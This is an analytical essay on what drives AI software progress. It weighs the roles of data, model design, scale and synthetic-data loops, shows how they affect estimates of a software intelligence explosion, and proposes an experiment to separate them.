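Ho credits Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, with the best argument for the importance of data. In August 2025, Millidge argued that forecasters should divide progress into compute, algorithms and data. He pointed out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributed the difference to larger data sets aimed at the tasks developers want models to do. He also noted that companies selling training data to AI developers have revenues of around $1 billion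 each.

He offered no measurements, and much of the data he described comes from experts paid to write questions and worked answers. Such data is neither a better algorithm nor the product of a data loop. Even if he is right that most "algorithmic" progress comes from data, the loop's share of that progress could be small.

Millidge proposed training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. The technology podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author published an experiment of this kind in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text, then trained small models on the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of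 12.0, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

Changing both at once gave a gain of about 1.57 times a year, or 15 times over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44 times. Because the two improvements overlap, the credit can't be divided exactly between them.

Patel's experiment used no synthetic data. Most of the collections are different selections from Common Crawl, and the newest one uses a classifier that predicts which pages will improve a model. The factor of 12.0 therefore measures how much better people became at choosing text, which is a form of human research. Patel also suspects that careful selection matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

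In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied model design and identified the growth of compute itself as a third possible source of progress. They replaced the components of a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. Most of the original components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Combined with the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older kind of network, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7.

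They then trained both kinds of network at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 times at one level of accuracy to 29 times at a higher one. Extending the trend to the compute of 2023 gives a factor of 352 for the switch to transformers. A better balance between model size and training text contributes a factor of 3.7, and the other changes contribute 2.6. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360. The threefold yearly rate from 2024 corresponds to about 22,000 over a similar period, and the remaining factor of 6.5 might come from data or many small improvements.

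If this is right, a developer that adopted the transformer in 2017 and then only bought more chips would have appeared to make steady software progress. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, one series of models improves 63% a year compared with LSTMs but not at all compared with ordinary transformers. Research produced the transformer, but the later measured gains come from scale.

The result depends on a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million weights, and it concerns how well a model predicts text. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. They allow up to a factor of 3 for data, based on earlier studies, and cite Patel's experiment as a sign that newer data sets could matter more. Better data improves benchmark scores more visibly than it improves text prediction, which may be why data looks so much more important in Patel's results.

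The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a rougher comparison in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and a small project, nanochat, now matches it for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, better use of the chips for 2.5 and better data for 8. He chose these numbers to multiply to 600, and the data is again carefully selected educational text, not the output of an amplified model.

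None of these comparisons covers reasoning models, where the data loop should matter most. Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's models at different amounts of pretraining compute, then used it to estimate how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match its reasoning successors. To match o1 on GPQA Diamond, it would have needed about 9 times as much. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a middle value of about 10. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute.

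Ho and Berg attribute roughly half of the gain to training and half to longer reasoning at the time of use. They base this split on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which users can run with or without extended thinking. The split is measured in orders of magnitude, so each half is about a factor of 3. Only the training half can carry over to a model that answers briefly. Even without extended thinking, though, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor.

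This factor of 3 is the best public estimate of how much reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts improved an early released model. The gain came from both an invention and the computation that produced the attempts, and the estimate cannot separate their contributions. The estimate also covers a single step, so the gain could be a one-time gain.

### How much a better teacher adds

A data loop can compound only if better models write better training data. DatologyAI, a company that sells data preparation for AI training, tested this for rewritten web pages in *BeyondWeb* (2025). Its researchers trained models with 1 billion weights on 10 billion tokens of good web text and 10 billion tokens that another model had written from it. The scores are averages over 14 benchmarks:

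| Source of the second 10 billion tokens | Student's average score |
|---|---|
| The same web text again | 45.5% |
| Summaries by an 8-billion-weight model | 46.7% |
| Rephrasing by a 1-billion-weight model | 47.3% |
| Rephrasing by a 3-billion-weight model | 48.8% |
| Rephrasing by an 8-billion-weight model | 49.2% |
| DatologyAI's full mixture of rewriting styles | 50.4% |

Making the writer eight times larger added 1.9 points, while keeping the 8-billion-weight writer and asking it to rephrase instead of summarise added 2.5. The researchers also compared four writers from different companies. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest benchmark scores but produced the best student, at 49.9%, while the strongest writer, Phi-4, produced one at 49.5%. DatologyAI has a commercial interest in the finding that method matters more than the writer's size, but other groups have reached similar conclusions.

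*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) generated more than a trillion tokens and found no benefit from using models with more than 1 billion weights to write the data. Turning pages into tables, mathematics problems, FAQs and tutorials worked best. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* also found that larger models do not necessarily write better data. However, a mixture of one third rephrased and two thirds natural text reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster at larger data budgets. Gains of that size would show up as software progress, and nearly all the credit would go to the people who chose the format and the mixture.

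These results concern rephrasing and might not apply to reasoning traces. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on traces, changing one step of the data-generation process at a time. In each, they produced 31,600 examples, trained the same 7-billion-weight Qwen model on them, and averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, coding and science.

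Replacing DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher with Alibaba's QwQ-32B raised the student's average by 1.9 points when the examples were coding problems and by 2.6 when they were mathematics problems. R1 itself outscored QwQ-32B on most of the tests, by 23 points on one set of engineering entrance problems. Students of a third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, scored 11 to 13 points below R1's. The choice of teacher clearly matters, but a teacher's own test scores are a poor guide to how well its students score. QwQ-32B's traces may be easier for a small student to learn from, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues on small models and strong reasoners.

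The choice of questions mattered about as much. With R1 writing all the answers, the best source of coding questions gave an average score 17.2 points higher than the worst. Using the best two sources worked better than mixing 16, and selecting harder questions, or ones that require longer answers, raised scores further.

More surprisingly for a theory of the data loop, checking the answers hardly helped. In mathematics, students trained on answers that a GPT model had approved scored 40.0, while those trained on a random selection scored 41.6. R1 may have answered most of these questions correctly, leaving the filter little to remove. A loop at the edge of a model's ability would produce many more wrong answers, so developers may still need verifiers there.

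### The effect on r

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate r by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research inputs. They measure growth in natural logarithms, so a tripling is 1.1. OpenAI's compute spending grew by 1.3 a year and its staff by 0.85. Ho and Whitfill weight compute at about two thirds, so research input grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15 a year. With software efficiency tripling each year, r is 1.1 ÷ 1.15, or just under 1.

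If software grows tenfold a year instead, the numerator is 2.3 and r doubles to 2.0. The data loop pushes the other way, because any growth that didn't come from research has to leave the numerator:

| Measured software progress per year | r if none came from the data loop | If a quarter did | If half did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| 5× | 1.40 | 1.05 | 0.70 |
| 10× | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

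Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of 1.2 for r is similarly sensitive. If a loop driven by compute produced half of the software growth behind that estimate, r falls to 0.6. At fixed compute, in the simplest version of their model, each doubling of software efficiency would then take 1.59 times as long as the last instead of 0.89 times. The acceleration disappears once r falls to 1, which happens if the loop supplied a share 1 − 1/r of past growth. For a measured r of 1.2, that share is one sixth.

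Progress would continue with an r of 0.6, because software gains from the loop still let the same chips run more AI researchers, who make further gains. If the loop adds software efficiency at a steady rate d and r is below 1, total growth settles at d ÷ (1 − r). With a loop that adds 0.2 orders of magnitude a year and an r of 0.6, the total is 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, or two and a half times the loop's own rate. This growth lasts only as long as the loop does.

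The correction matters less if compute for experiments is a tight bottleneck. Ho and Whitfill calculate that when AI can multiply research labour but not chips, the quantity that determines whether progress accelerates is about a third of r. Even the r value of 2.0 then gives only about 0.67, which is too low for acceleration regardless of how much the loop contributed.

### When data gains depend on research

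The fall from 1.2 to 0.6 assumes that extra research effort would not have sped up the data loop. This is doubtful. Staff at DeepSeek and Zhipu chose the problems their models trained on, Guha and colleagues needed a long series of experiments to discover which questions work, and a person wrote or selected every verifier in these systems.

Automated researchers could do the same work. Ho and Whitfill say that evidence that data plays a large role would lower their estimate of the chance of a software explosion, but add that AI could check and filter data, write more varied problems and build training environments. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, told Patel that many past improvements in pretraining data look like something automated researchers could find by testing. If so, automating research would also speed up the data gains, so removing them from r would be a mistake.

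The correction can allow for this. Let s be the share of past software growth that came from the loop, and let k be the portion of the loop's gains that would rise and fall with research effort in the way ordinary software progress does. Then

corrected r = measured r × (1 − s × (1 − k))

With a measured r of 1.2 and s of 0.5, the corrected value is 0.6 if k is 0, 0.9 if k is 0.5, and 1.2 if k is 1. It stays above 1 only if k is more than two thirds.

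The history of Go programs suggests that k depends on the period being forecast. Within a single AlphaGo Zero run, k was close to zero, but over two years, research such as Wu's work on KataGo made each chip far more productive. Language models probably need research sooner than Go programs do, because their developers have to keep supplying harder problems and verifiers that can still check the answers.

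After AI takes over research, a company with a fixed number of chips might have ten times the research effort within months. New filters and problem sets could raise the gain from each round, but the models would still have to generate attempts and train on them using the same chips. During those months, k is probably well below 1 and the uncorrected r is too high. If the new methods keep reducing the compute each round needs, the forecast based on the uncorrected r becomes more reasonable over time.

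### An experiment to separate them

A developer could measure the two contributions by varying the teacher and the method separately. The method is everything that people design: the problems, verifiers, filters and training algorithm. In one experiment, the developer would start with a base model and its 2024 method, then run the loop for several rounds, changing only the teacher and replacing it each round with the latest student. In a second experiment, the developer would keep the original teacher and update the method to the 2025 and 2026 versions.

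The improved teacher has to come from the frozen loop, because the company's actual 2026 model would confound the comparison with two more years of research. Each run should also train the same base model, use the same total compute (including the compute that generates the data), and allow the same number of tokens per answer in testing. To express the results as effective compute, the developer would compare the scores with those of models pretrained with different amounts of compute.

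With invented results, in orders of magnitude of effective compute:

| | Original teacher | Teacher after several frozen rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 method | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2026 method | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The better teacher alone adds 0.4 and the better method alone adds 0.6. Using both adds another 0.3, perhaps because the improved teacher can solve the harder problems in the newer set. The loop therefore accounts for 0.4 to 0.7 of the total 1.3, or 31% to 54%. A measured r of 1.2 falls to 0.83 if the shared 0.3 is credited to research, or to 0.55 if it is credited to the loop.

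Existing studies cover parts of this design. Guha and colleagues varied teachers and methods separately, but they used teachers from different companies and ran only one round. DatologyAI did the same for rephrased text, where the model doing the rephrasing hardly needs to reason. Patel's grid crossed data with model design, but used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/360,000 of the compute that pretrained DeepSeek-V3. If gains depend on scale as strongly as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, small experiments could split the credit incorrectly.

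Cost is not the main obstacle for post-training. Ten runs the size of DeepSeek's work on R1 would cost about $3 million, excluding the base model, although runs on the largest current models would cost much more. Pretraining would be far more expensive because every cell of the table needs a full pretraining run.

To estimate k, a company would have to vary research effort too. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. A company could also give two teams the same model, chips and data loop, but let only one of them do research on the loop. If the team that only keeps the loop running progresses as fast, research effort isn't driving the gains.

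One reader of their essay doubted that such experiments were feasible and preferred to study which real tasks in AI research remain hard to automate. That would help forecast when AI takes over research, but it wouldn't show how much software progress research has been causing. Even the frozen arm alone would help answer that question. If several rounds with an old method reproduced less than a sixth of what a company achieved over the same period, a measured r of 1.2 would stay above 1.
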